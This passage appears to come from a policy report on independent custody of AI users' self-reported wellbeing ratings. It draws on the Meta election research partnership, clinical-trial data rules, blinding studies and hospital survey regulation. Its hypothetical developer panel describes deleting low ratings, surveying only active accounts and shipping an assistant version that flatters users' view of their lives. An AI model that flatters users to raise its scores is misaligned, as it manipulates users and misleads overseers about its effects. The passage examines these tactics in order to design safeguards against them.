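Wagner explained what he meant in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics had the final say over methods, interpretation and the framing of the papers, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and did not let them invent new features to test. They could read the analysis code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had users' raw data on their own computers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes the stronger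 criticism that Meta had to approve every experimental design, which could steer the project away from designs likely to find harm.

One incident shows how dependence on a company can limit research even when nobody acts in bad faith. A team of academics asked Meta for data on who followed whom on the platform, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that the network data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, and mentioned some that another team in the project was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta had held back information. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

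Meta also influenced which results appeared first. Its researchers recommended starting with the platform experiments. They had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. There were ordinary reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. But the early headlines were largely about how little Facebook seemed to change people's politics.

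A developer could get a similar result from the invented panel without hiding any answers. Suppose it knows from internal work that two versions differ by only 0.05 in their effect on life satisfaction, and it invites a university to compare them using 1,000 answers for each version. The university has about a 9% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it finds none, the developer can truthfully announce that independent researchers found no significant effect. If the developer suspects that one version makes people much more reliant on the assistant, it can choose not to offer the answers about reliance.

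The academics' control did not extend beyond their papers. Clegg wrote that the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, officials at *Science* and some of the academics thought Meta was overstating or mischaracterising the findings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta reportedly asked *Science* to add a question mark to the end of its coverage's headline, "Wired to Split", but the journal declined. Meta had also wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when the two academic leaders objected.

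In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's usual feed around the 2020 election, reducing the misinformation in it. The academics had compared the chronological feed with this altered one, so their results may not describe Facebook in normal times. Meta had said publicly in 2020 that it was taking emergency measures. Similarly, if a panel compares versions of an assistant, the developer could alter one version halfway through the month while the custodian still treats it as the same product.

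Even data that a company hands over can mislead if only the company can tell whether it is complete. Social Science One, an organisation set up to arrange partnerships between companies and academics, had received a large dataset from Facebook about the links people saw and shared. In 2021 Facebook acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not identified. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published itself, and without that report he would have had little to compare them with.

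### The case against sole custody

The Center for Humane Technology draws on this history in a 2026 essay for Humane Evals, its programme for measuring how AI affects people's thinking, emotions and relationships. The Center accepts that sharing such data raises serious privacy concerns but thinks leaving it solely with companies is riskier. The essay's main example is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. The public knows how those conversations developed only because his family found the records and sued. The Center isn't neutral, since it advised the family's lawyers, but its point about how the records came to light doesn't depend on who was to blame.

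It also objects to one-off partnerships such as OpenAI's with MIT. They run for a limited time, and researchers need contacts inside the company even to ask for one. The researchers have to trust that the data are accurate and complete, as those who used Facebook's dataset did. They may also hesitate to publish unflattering findings if they hope to be invited back.

For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could identify a connection from the article itself in only 20%. This definition of a tie is broad enough to include writing a paper with a Microsoft employee. Articles on mental health were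 about as likely to have ties as the rest, so the study gives no sign that companies have concentrated on the subject closest to self-ratings. Ties were scarce in work on how the platforms operate. That would fit with companies steering researchers towards users' behaviour, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove this happened.

The Center proposes two routes and wants researchers to pursue both. Under one, AI companies would build a common system through which researchers could send questions to all of them. The American drug regulator uses a similar system, Sentinel, to monitor the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records, and researchers send in queries and receive only the answers. A common system for AI companies would replace private negotiations with standing rules and let researchers compare companies. The Center concedes that the system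 depends on the companies' willingness to take part.

The other route is data donation, in which users give their conversations directly to researchers. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how researchers used logs of nearly 400,000 messages, donated by 19 people, to study how person and chatbot each sustained a delusion. No company had to approve that work. But conversations donated because something went wrong can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong, and the Center expects any donated collection to over-represent the kind of people who donate.

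The Center's proposals are mainly meant for chat logs and work differently for self-ratings. A query system would leave the developer with exclusive control of the ratings. If the developer had deleted low ratings, every researcher who queried the system would get the same inflated average. Sentinel is less exposed to this problem because the hospitals and insurers that hold the records don't make the drugs.

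Donation suits ratings better in one respect, because a person can answer a single question without handing over months of private conversation. But donors can't easily supply the context, since many wouldn't know which version of the assistant they had used that month.

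## How do clinical trials keep patients' answers out of the sponsor's sole control?

Drug companies face a similar conflict of interest. A company testing a new medicine often needs patients to rate their own pain, tiredness or mood, and it could earn a great deal if those ratings favour its product. Regulators still let the company run the trial, but they expect someone else to hold the answers too.

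### The parties and the patient's report

The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, starts and manages the trial and arranges its funding. Investigators, usually doctors at hospitals or clinics, run the trial at their own sites and are responsible for the patients there. Service providers are firms that handle particular tasks, such as running the app in which patients record their symptoms. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), assess the company's application to sell the drug and can inspect the records behind it.

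The FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) defines a patient-reported outcome as any report on a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, without a clinician or anyone else interpreting the response. If a doctor turned "not too bad" into a 3, the score would not qualify. The definition is slightly broader than that of an unassisted self-rating, because a trained interviewer may ask the questions.

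The FDA is wary of ratings from patients who know which treatment they are getting, because those on the new drug may overestimate its benefit. It encourages sponsors to ask patients which group they think they were in. Whoever runs a panel of AI users could likewise ask them which version they think they had. It seems feasible to compare two versions without telling people which one they have, but a comparison of users with non-users can't be blinded this way because people know whether they use an assistant. Meta raised the same difficulty about its study of people who left Facebook.

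### One diary entry, from phone to analysis

Suppose a woman in a migraine trial rates her pain from 0 to 10 in an app each evening, and on Tuesday she enters 6. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) and its *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) cover most of what should happen to that rating. The second is the European edition of a standard from ICH, the international council in which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules.

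The app should not fill in an answer for the patient, and only she should know her password. The app takes the time from an outside source, so changing the phone's clock won't backdate an entry. The phone holds the only copy of her answer until she submits it. If the app lets her change the answer before then, it should record the change.

The app then sends the entry to a server, often one run by a service provider. Once a tested process has shown that the server's copy matches the original, it counts as a certified copy, and the app may delete the one on the phone. The patient should normally be able to see her earlier answers, unless seeing them might bias later ones. But she may have no copy of her own, so whoever controls the server could control the only record of what she entered.

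The investigator should be able to read a patient's diary entry soon after it is made and download a certified copy at that time. Prompt access matters because a sudden rise in pain might call for a change of treatment. The sponsor may review entries during the trial, but it sees a code number instead of a name. The investigator's site can trace the code back to the patient. In a blinded trial, the sponsor's staff who deal with the sites should not normally know which treatment a patient is getting.

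On Wednesday she realises that she meant 9. Patients usually can't change an answer in the app after submitting it, so she phones the clinic. The staff note the call and request a correction. The audit trail keeps both numbers and records who made the change, when and why. The sponsor should not change her answer unless it has a good reason, the investigator has agreed in advance and someone documents the change. It also should not block a justified correction. A correction made much later needs a strong justification, because a daily diary is meant to collect people's answers before they forget.

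Before the final analysis, the investigator signs to confirm the site's data and the sponsor restricts editing. The sponsor's statisticians then work from an extract of the database, following a plan that states in advance which patients they will leave out. If anyone changes the 9 after the statisticians learn who took the drug, the investigator should authorise the change and the sponsor should disclose it in the trial report. Inspectors have read-only access to the database and can check the sponsor's 9 against the investigator's copy.

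### From a warning to a rule

Patients usually handed paper diaries to the investigator, who kept the diary or a certified copy. Electronic diaries could send the answers straight to the sponsor or its contractor. FDA therefore advised in 2009 that sponsors should avoid exclusive control of source documents, the original records of what patients reported. Sponsors should also avoid sending answers from the device without an audit trail, keeping a single database with no backup, and letting anyone except the investigator's team modify the original data. FDA states that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, so this advice was not legally binding.

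Under section 6.6 of EMA's 2023 guideline, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data at any time, and it must be possible to check everything the sponsor holds against a copy that the sponsor does not hold or has never held. A server does not meet these requirements if it is under the sponsor's sole control or run by a service provider that isn't independent of the sponsor.

An arrangement also fails if the sponsor receives the data first and then passes copies to the investigators. Suppose the developer in the invented panel receives 1,000 ratings, deletes the lowest 50 and sends the rest to a university. Both copies contain the same 950 answers, so comparing them would not reveal the deletion. If respondents had sent their answers directly to the university, it would have all 1,000 and could see that 50 were missing from the developer's copy. The developer could instead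 change 100 answers from 5 to 7, which would also raise the average by 0.2. Both copies would then have 1,000 answers, and the university would have to compare individual answers to find the change.

An audit trail alone is weaker protection because it is stored in the same system as the data, so someone with complete control of that system might be able to rewrite both. The EMA tries to make this harder by asking that different people administer the database and the application, but two employees of the same sponsor could still cooperate.

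EMA also allows a sponsor to use an independent tamper-proof ledger instead of an independent provider, if the sponsor justifies and documents the choice. Such a ledger lets others detect later changes to the data, though EMA says only that it "may provide comparable security". An AI developer could use one to keep the ratings on its own servers while outsiders held the means to check them. But outsiders couldn't use the ledger to detect changes made before an answer reached it.

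EMA is more flexible about trials that investigators start themselves, where a hospital may be the sponsor. The hospital's central IT department may host the data if it has no other part in running the trial and the agreements explain its independence in advance. A developer's security team may also be separate from its product team, but the comparison is weak if both teams report to executives whose company profits from the scores, though a hospital can also want its own treatment to succeed.

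The international standard, EMA's ICH guideline, has a shorter rule. Its main provisions took effect in the European Union in July 2025. Under section 3.16.1, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of data captured in tools such as electronic diaries, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". The rule is meant to expose tampering, even if it can't stop it. These documents show what regulators want to guard against, but they aren't evidence of how often sponsors have tampered with answers.

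### How much the sponsor still controls

The sponsor pays for the trial, chooses the investigators and service providers, and is responsible for the design, including the questions patients answer. It also writes the statistical plan and usually carries out the analysis. The rules allow all of this but forbid the sponsor from having sole control of patients' answers. If the panel followed the same rules, the developer could still fund it, write the questions and calculate the averages, as long as somebody independent received the original answers.

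Whoever holds the data outside the sponsor may still depend on the sponsor for money. Investigators' agreements with the sponsor cover payment, and the sponsor generally selects the provider that hosts the data. Section 6.6 doesn't set a test for how independent a provider must be. An investigator who hopes to take part in the next trial has some reason to avoid a dispute with the sponsor, much like an academic who hopes for another invitation from Meta. But the second copy is useful even if investigators avoid disputes, because inspectors can ask to see it.

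A large trial also divides the second copy of the data among its sites. With 40 sites, each investigator holds the answers of that site's patients, so a sponsor would need the help of all 40 investigators to alter the whole dataset without leaving a mismatch. If one university held the entire second copy of the panel's answers, the developer would need only that university's help.

A second copy doesn't stop a sponsor from asking a question worded to get favorable answers or picking the best of twenty results, so other rules address those problems. The FDA reviews whether a questionnaire measures what the sponsor claims, and it usually treats an analysis as exploratory if the sponsor thought of it after seeing the results. If an AI developer found that a new version appeared to help one age group out of twenty, under the FDA's approach that finding would be a reason to run another study but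 wouldn't support a claim.

The sponsor may also end a trial early, but it should promptly tell the investigators and regulators why. It should generally publish the results once the analysis is complete. Under such rules, Meta would have had to tell outsiders at the time why it was stopping Project Mercury.

### Who sees the results before the end

During a long trial, someone also needs to notice if the drug is hurting people, but a sponsor that watches the results come in may be tempted to change the trial to suit them. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts that reviews the results at intervals and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. Such committees have existed since the 1960s, according to *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory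 staff.

The data monitoring committee (DMC) can look at combined results for each treatment group while the trial is still running, as the trial-services company Advarra explains in *Understanding FDA's 2024 Draft Guidance on DMCs*. The sponsor's staff can usually join an open session about matters such as recruitment. The committee compares the groups in a closed session, normally with only the statistician who prepared the figures. FDA advises keeping separate minutes of the two sessions and can ask for both after the trial, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*.

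The committee's power is limited, since the sponsor sets it up and it only makes recommendations. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research, according to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) by the law firm Hall Render. For other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The FDA's guidance on that decision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026.

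For the panel, a committee could review each version's scores every month and tell the developer only whether to keep, change or withdraw it. This would work like the alarm for large falls in scores, except that the committee could also consider why scores had fallen or whether unhappy users had stopped answering.

The committee would have to allow for how many times it compares the scores. Suppose it compares a new version with the old one every month, using 1,000 fresh answers for each, and recommends withdrawal if the new one scores more than 0.18 lower. Even if the two versions have identical effects, the committee has roughly a one in four chance of recommending withdrawal within a year. Raising the threshold to 0.27 reduces that chance to under 2%. The committee would still detect a version that lowered scores by 0.4 about nine times in ten in any given month.

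### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

Most of the roles in a trial have a rough counterpart in the panel.

| Role in a trial | Main task | Counterpart in the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Pays for and designs the trial | The developer |
| Investigator | Looks after patients, has an independent copy, agrees to corrections | A research body, for the copy and corrections only |
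| Service provider | Runs the diary app and server | A survey or hosting firm |
| Monitoring committee | Sees interim results and advises | Outside experts who see version-level scores |
| Regulator | Inspects records and assesses the application | None |

The investigator is the hardest to replace. If the migraine patient enters 10 every night for a week, the doctor responsible for her should see the entries. But a panel member could rate her life 0 for three months, and a research body could store every rating correctly, without anyone having a duty to contact her. The research body could hire clinicians to follow up on low ratings, but they would need to know who gave them, and some people might then answer less frankly.

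In a trial, the site knows who the patient is and the sponsor sees a code, but in the panel the developer supplies the list of users and already knows their accounts. The research body may know only an e-mail address. A code therefore protects panel members from the developer only if another organisation assigns it and keeps the key. Even without the key, the developer may be able to work out who gave a rating if it receives individual ratings with enough detail, such as age, country and the date someone started using the assistant.

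A trial's sponsor can also wait for the comparison between treatments because the trial has a planned end date, when the data will be complete. A monthly panel could run for as long as the assistant exists, and the scores for one version can always influence the next. Delaying the release of scores would in effect make each version a separate trial, but the developer would choose when each trial ended.

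A drug also stays much the same during a trial, which helps. Under EMA's ICH guideline, a sponsor that changes the formulation significantly should have the results of any further studies needed to show whether the change matters before the new formulation is used. The sponsor should also keep enough of the product to recheck its specifications later, although this doesn't usually apply to unmodified medicines already on sale. A developer can change an assistant overnight without changing its name. The closest equivalent to keeping drug samples would be to keep a working copy of each version, with its settings and instructions, so that someone could later check what users were talking to in a given month.

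The largest gap in the comparison is that AI developers have no equivalent of the drug regulator. Much of the guidance for trials is not legally binding in itself, but sponsors have a strong reason to follow it because doubts about the data can put approval to sell the drug at risk. EMA advises against using systems from a service provider that won't accept inspections. An AI developer doesn't need anyone to accept its users' life-satisfaction scores before it releases a new version. It could agree to the same conditions in a contract with a research body, which could sue or complain publicly if the developer broke them. But the research body couldn't keep the product off the market, and the developer could decline to renew the contract.

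## Does taking assessment away from the sponsor change the findings?

Regulators want a copy of patients' answers kept outside the sponsor's control because they worry about tampering, but nobody seems to have measured how much the copy changes the findings. In related work, researchers have measured how results change when the people judging them don't know which treatment a patient had, and whether trials that companies fund or analyse themselves produce more favourable results.

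Blinding, independence and custody are different things, though writers on this subject often confuse them. An assessor is blinded if they don't know which treatment the patient had, and independent if they don't work for the sponsor or gain from the result. Custody concerns who holds the answers. A company employee can be blinded, and a university doctor with no tie to the company can know who got the drug. Both may enter their scores in a database that only the company controls.

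### Two assessors for the same patient

The cleanest evidence on blinding comes from trials in which two people judged the same patients and only one of them knew the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe angina was. For each trial, the paper divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. Each odds ratio was the odds that treatment failed in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. The average was 0.64, so the unblinded assessors made treatments look considerably better.

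Suppose blinded assessors find that 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated patients failed to recover. If unblinded assessors had the average bias and also counted 50 failures in the untreated group, they would report about 30 in the treated group.

In the typical trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors were also lenient towards both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the comparison groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. An average on a 0-to-10 scale is harder to shift than a count of failures. Raising 3% of the panel's 1,000 answers by two points each would move the mean by only 0.06.

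Assessors who score patients on a scale show a similar bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40) from 16 trials. That would be almost half a point on the panel's scale.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough guide to how much that person wanted the treatment to work. They found no clear link between involvement and bias. This was a weak test, with only 21 trials, but the 0.64 is evidence about the effect of what assessors knew, and we can infer little from it about the effect of who employed them.

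### A larger study that found almost no effect

Eight years later, some of the same researchers got a very different answer. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of the same question, and covered 1,153 trials in all. It compared trials that used blinding with those that didn't within each meta-analysis. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, which means no exaggeration. Four earlier studies that compared separate trials had also averaged 1.01.

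The two designs test slightly different things. When two people assess the same patient, the treatment, the hospital and the patient's condition are the same, but separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, trials with blinded assessors were more likely to have properly concealed which group the next patient would join, which should have made blinding look more important than it is. Other differences could have hidden its effect. Unblinded trials may more often take place in ordinary practice, where patients skip doses and treatments work less well, and this could offset their assessors' optimism.

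Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and researchers may be more likely to pay for a second set when they expect the first to be biased. The figure of 0.64 could therefore overstate the bias in trials in general.

The results conflict less than the averages suggest, because a ratio of about 0.9 falls inside both uncertainty intervals. Moustgaard and colleagues did not recommend giving up blinding. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concludes from the trials with two sets of assessors that a lack of blinding probably exaggerates benefits. It rates the certainty of that conclusion as moderate and the certainty of the comparisons between trials as low.

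### Rereading cancer scans

Cancer researchers have tested this on a larger scale. In many trials, the local doctor, who often knows which drug the patient is taking, reads the scans to judge whether a tumour has grown. Sponsors may also send the scans to central reviewers who don't know the treatment, an arrangement called blinded independent central review.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local doctors' readings with those of central reviewers in trials where doctors and patients knew the treatment. Local doctors' readings made drugs look slightly better at delaying tumour growth or death, with an average ratio of 0.95. If central reviewers found that a drug cut the rate of growth or death by 30%, local doctors would typically find a cut of about 33%. The two groups did not differ on how often tumours shrank, with a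 ratio of 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) in 74 reports.

*Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) covers every randomised cancer trial that the drug company Roche supported between 2006 and 2020 and that had both readings. The researchers all worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, and they describe central review as very costly, so the company would gain if regulators stopped asking for it. Even so, their result is close to Funada's, with a bias of about 6% when doctors knew the treatment and about 1% when they didn't.

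| What the researchers compared | Source | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unblinded and blinded assessors of the same patients | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Separate trials with unblinded and blinded assessors | Moustgaard and colleagues | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |
| Local and central readings, treatment known | Funada and colleagues | 92 | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) |
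| Local and central readings, all Roche trials | Lian and colleagues | 46 | 0.96 (0.93–0.99) |

A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded or local assessors favoured the treatment. The Roche figures are inverted here to match the direction of the others.

Even a small average bias can matter in a close case. Roche's trials included 46 comparisons that formally tested whether the drug delayed growth. The local doctors' and central reviewers' readings led to the same verdict in 40. In five, the drug passed only on the local doctors' reading, and in one it passed only on the central reviewers'.

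One likely reason for the small bias is that doctors measure tumours by detailed written rules, which leave less room for optimism than a judgment about how well someone walks. A comparison group also helps, since optimism about every patient largely cancels out when the groups are compared. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, found that local doctors overestimated how many patients responded in cancer trials without a comparison group. For the same reason, a difference in users' ratings between two versions of an assistant is more trustworthy than a single average, such as 7 out of 10.

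The central reviewers in these "independent" reviews are independent of the hospital, but the sponsor organises and manages their work. The cancer studies therefore show that blinding adds little when the measurement is fairly objective, but they don't show what would happen if the sponsor had no part in the assessment.

This research contains some evidence about custody of the data. Of 149 reports of trials in which both groups had judged tumour growth, only 92 gave both results. Funada and colleagues sent 121 e-mails asking authors for missing details and got 15 replies. One author supplied enough data, and the other 14 said they could not access it. If sponsors are less willing to publish results when the readings disagree, the true bias is larger than 5%, and researchers can't find out how much larger without the sponsors' data.

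### Who pays and who analyses

Studies of funding address independence more directly. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, pooled 75 studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, interval 1.17 to 1.37). Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

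Poor blinding doesn't explain the difference, because company-funded studies were 25% more likely to have adequate blinding (interval 5% to 50%), as Lundh and colleagues reported in a journal version of the review. The other items on the standard bias checklist couldn't explain it either. A company can get more favorable results by choosing a weak rival treatment or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also get them honestly, by funding large trials only of drugs that already look promising. We can't tell from the review how much each of these contributes. Its searches ended in 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026.

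*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later paper, compares 409 company-sponsored trials by who analysed them and, separately, by who funded them. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of the trials that only company staff had analysed and in 87.4% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.8, interval 0.9 to 3.9). The difference by funding was clearer. Results were favourable in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding (odds ratio 2.9, interval 1.5 to 5.4). Highly cited trials are not a typical sample, since a drug that fails attracts less attention.

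None of this evidence isolates the effect of who holds the data, partly because outsiders so rarely hold it. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. They found only one in which academics entered the data without the sponsor or a firm it had hired.

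### *JAMA*'s rule on outside statisticians

From July 2005, *JAMA*, the Journal of the American Medical Association, would publish company-sponsored trials only if a statistician at an academic institution had analysed the data. The rule followed a series of scandals in which drug companies had hidden or manipulated unfavourable results, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013). Catherine DeAngelis, then the editor, told American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned an analysis, she could ring the dean of the statistician's institution.

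Some statisticians objected. *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006), a letter in the *BMJ*, repeats the point that academics have their own biases and usually escape the regulatory scrutiny that companies face.

The journal then published fewer company-backed trials. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted trials with any company funding or support in the three years before the rule and the three years after.

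| Journal | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 |

Companies may have sent their trials elsewhere. Wager and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had no figures on which trials companies submitted. *JAMA* also published fewer trials for which a company had only supplied the drug or shared the cost, which doesn't fit this explanation well because academics usually analyse those trials anyway.

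No other major journal adopted the rule, and *JAMA* dropped it in June 2013. The journal's new editor, Howard Bauchner, wrote that the extra analyses had generally not changed the results meaningfully over the previous two years (news report reposted on the blog uk4sure, 2013). He also argued that editors could now judge trials more easily because they had better access to protocols and statistical plans (Policy & Medicine, *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials*, 2013). Only three months earlier, he and a colleague had advised that academics not employed by the funder should do the analysis (American College of Cardiology, *Trust No One?*, 2013).

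Bauchner's experience is a good reason not to expect much from outside analysis alone. But it is an editor's account of two years, and the rule could have been useful even if the second analysis almost never disagreed with the first. Companies that expected a disagreement could go to another journal, and the rule gave those that stayed a reason to be careful, an argument that *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* also records. And a statistician who receives a file from the sponsor can recalculate every figure in it without discovering that 50 patients are missing.

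### When the respondent is the assessor

In the monthly panel, the people who use the assistant also give the ratings, so they would still know they use an assistant if the form and the database moved to a university.

Trials of psychotherapy face the same difficulty because, as Moustgaard and colleagues point out, researchers sometimes can't keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* warns that assessors who know who had the treatment often favour it, consciously or not. A questionnaire that patients fill in themselves removes the assessor, but the patients still know whether they had the therapy.

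This knowledge can affect ratings a great deal. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to know or not know which treatment they were getting. Patients who knew reported benefits that were 0.56 standard deviations larger. The same shift in the panel would be 1.1 points, about six times the gap between two versions.

The 0.56 comes from trials of complementary and alternative medicine, whose patients may have had unusually high hopes. Moustgaard and colleagues' own comparison of separate trials gave an average ratio of 0.91 for patients' reports. The interval, from 0.61 to 1.34, is consistent with a large exaggeration or none. Only 33 of the 132 trials in that comparison had blinded their patients. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, a more recent survey of such research, concludes that patients who know which treatment they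 are getting probably overestimate its benefits substantially.

Expectations matter less when the panel compares two versions of the assistant and nobody knows which one they have, because expectations should be about the same for both versions and mostly cancel out. When the panel compares users with non-users, expectations could account for the whole difference, no matter who holds the answers.

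Participants who know they are in the comparison group also drop out more often than those who know they are getting the treatment, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. Panel members who learn that they still have the old version might likewise stop answering. A custodian can send reminders and report how many people in each group stopped.

### Which distortions outside custody could reduce

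An outside custodian could reduce distortions that arise after a version has users and before results are published. With a complete list of users, it can include those who gave up on a new version. It can keep the low ratings, follow a plan written before the answers came in, and publish all twelve comparisons instead of the best six. The evidence that this would help is indirect. The cancer studies show that results go missing when sponsors control them, and the funding studies show an advantage for sponsors that better blinding hasn't removed. *JAMA*'s experience suggests that, at least when outsiders work from data the sponsor supplied, checking the arithmetic adds the least.

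Having an outside body hold the ratings wouldn't remove people's expectations or any framing effect the assistant has had on them over the preceding months. It also wouldn't fix a poor question or an unfair comparison if the developer still designed the study.

Suppose a new version makes no difference to people's lives, and the true average is 7.0. The developer surveys only active accounts, which adds 0.2, and deletes the lowest 50 ratings, which adds about 0.2 more. The new version also describes people's lives to them more favourably, which adds another 0.2. A developer with sole custody would report about 7.6. An outside custodian with a full list of users would report 7.2. Readers would have more reason to believe that figure, although it would still be 0.2 too high.

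## When is an outside survey organisation independent?

An outside custodian may have reasons to please the developer. Suppose a survey firm runs the monthly panel under a contract that the developer renews each year. The firm could keep its client happy without falsifying anything, by accepting a list of active accounts without asking who was missing, or by agreeing that the 50 lowest answers looked careless.

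Hospitals and factories have worked with hired outsiders for much longer than AI companies have, and some of their experience is directly relevant to writing such a contract.

### Hospital surveys under government rules

People who have just stayed in an American hospital may receive a questionnaire called HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older Americans, is responsible for the survey. Most questions are about care, such as whether nurses showed courtesy and respect, but patients also rate their own mental or emotional health.

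Many hospitals surveyed their patients before HCAHPS, but without a common standard, nobody could fairly compare the results. According to CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines* (2024), government researchers drafted a shared questionnaire and CMS tested it in 132 hospitals in 2003. The researchers later dropped the questions about courtesy and respect, and an outside standards body, the National Quality Forum, recommended restoring them. Hospitals can now add up to twelve questions of their own, but only after the official ones, where they are less likely to affect how patients answer those.

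When a man goes home after a hip operation, his hospital can hire a survey firm that CMS has approved, or get approval to run the survey itself. Whoever runs it starts from a file of every discharged patient who meets the eligibility rules, draws a random sample and gives each person a random code number. If the sample includes him, he might get an e-mail with his own link, then a paper form or a phone call if he doesn't respond. Nobody who provides direct patient care may conduct the phone interviews. The firm sends his answers to a national database, and CMS publishes the hospital's official scores on a public website for comparing hospitals.

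CMS's *HCAHPS Minimum Business Requirements* (2025) applies much the same rules to survey firms and to hospitals that run their own surveys, though it asks firms for more experience. Both must keep the patient lists and the answers for at least three years and let CMS's team visit their premises. They must also do all the work in the United States so that the team can carry out its checks.

Hospitals have a financial reason to comply. A hospital that doesn't submit the required data gets a smaller annual increase in what CMS pays it. If the hospital or its survey firm breaks the rules, CMS may not publish the hospital's scores, which can also affect the increase. Since the 2016 fiscal year, the survey scores have also made up a quarter of each hospital's total score in a federal program that ties payment to performance.

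The hospital still chooses and hires the firm. A newly approved firm that finds no hospital client within two years loses its approval, so a firm with a reputation for low scores could have trouble staying in business. The harm is limited because the firm can do little to help a client. It doesn't write the official questions, decide which patients are eligible or control publication.

It also can't gain much by choosing a survey method that tends to produce higher scores. In 2006, CMS randomly assigned patients to answer by post, by phone, by post with a follow-up call, or through an automated phone system. CMS used the results to work out how to adjust hospitals' scores for the survey method and for patient characteristics such as age and education.

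A developer that hires its own survey firm faces no such adjustment. Suppose it tries out five honest firms whose reminders, layouts and question order shift the panel's average up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Each firm collects 1,000 answers, and the developer hires the one with the highest average. Not counting luck, this choice will raise the developer's average by about 0.1 points for as long as it keeps that firm.

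The Care Quality Commission, a national regulator, runs England's NHS Patient Survey Programme instead of leaving the surveys to each hospital.

The existence of rules doesn't show that hospitals follow them, though, and hospitals still supply the patient lists. CMS also publishes HCAHPS scores partly to give hospitals a reason to improve, which encourages them to pursue the scores. A hospital might respond by answering call bells faster, or by coaching its nurses to use the questionnaire's wording at the bedside. An honest survey firm could record either as better care, just as it would record a version of an assistant that flatters users as an improvement in their lives.

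### The auditors of Gujarat

The HCAHPS rules limit what a hired firm can do. An experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much a firm's reports would change if the organisation it measures could no longer hire it.

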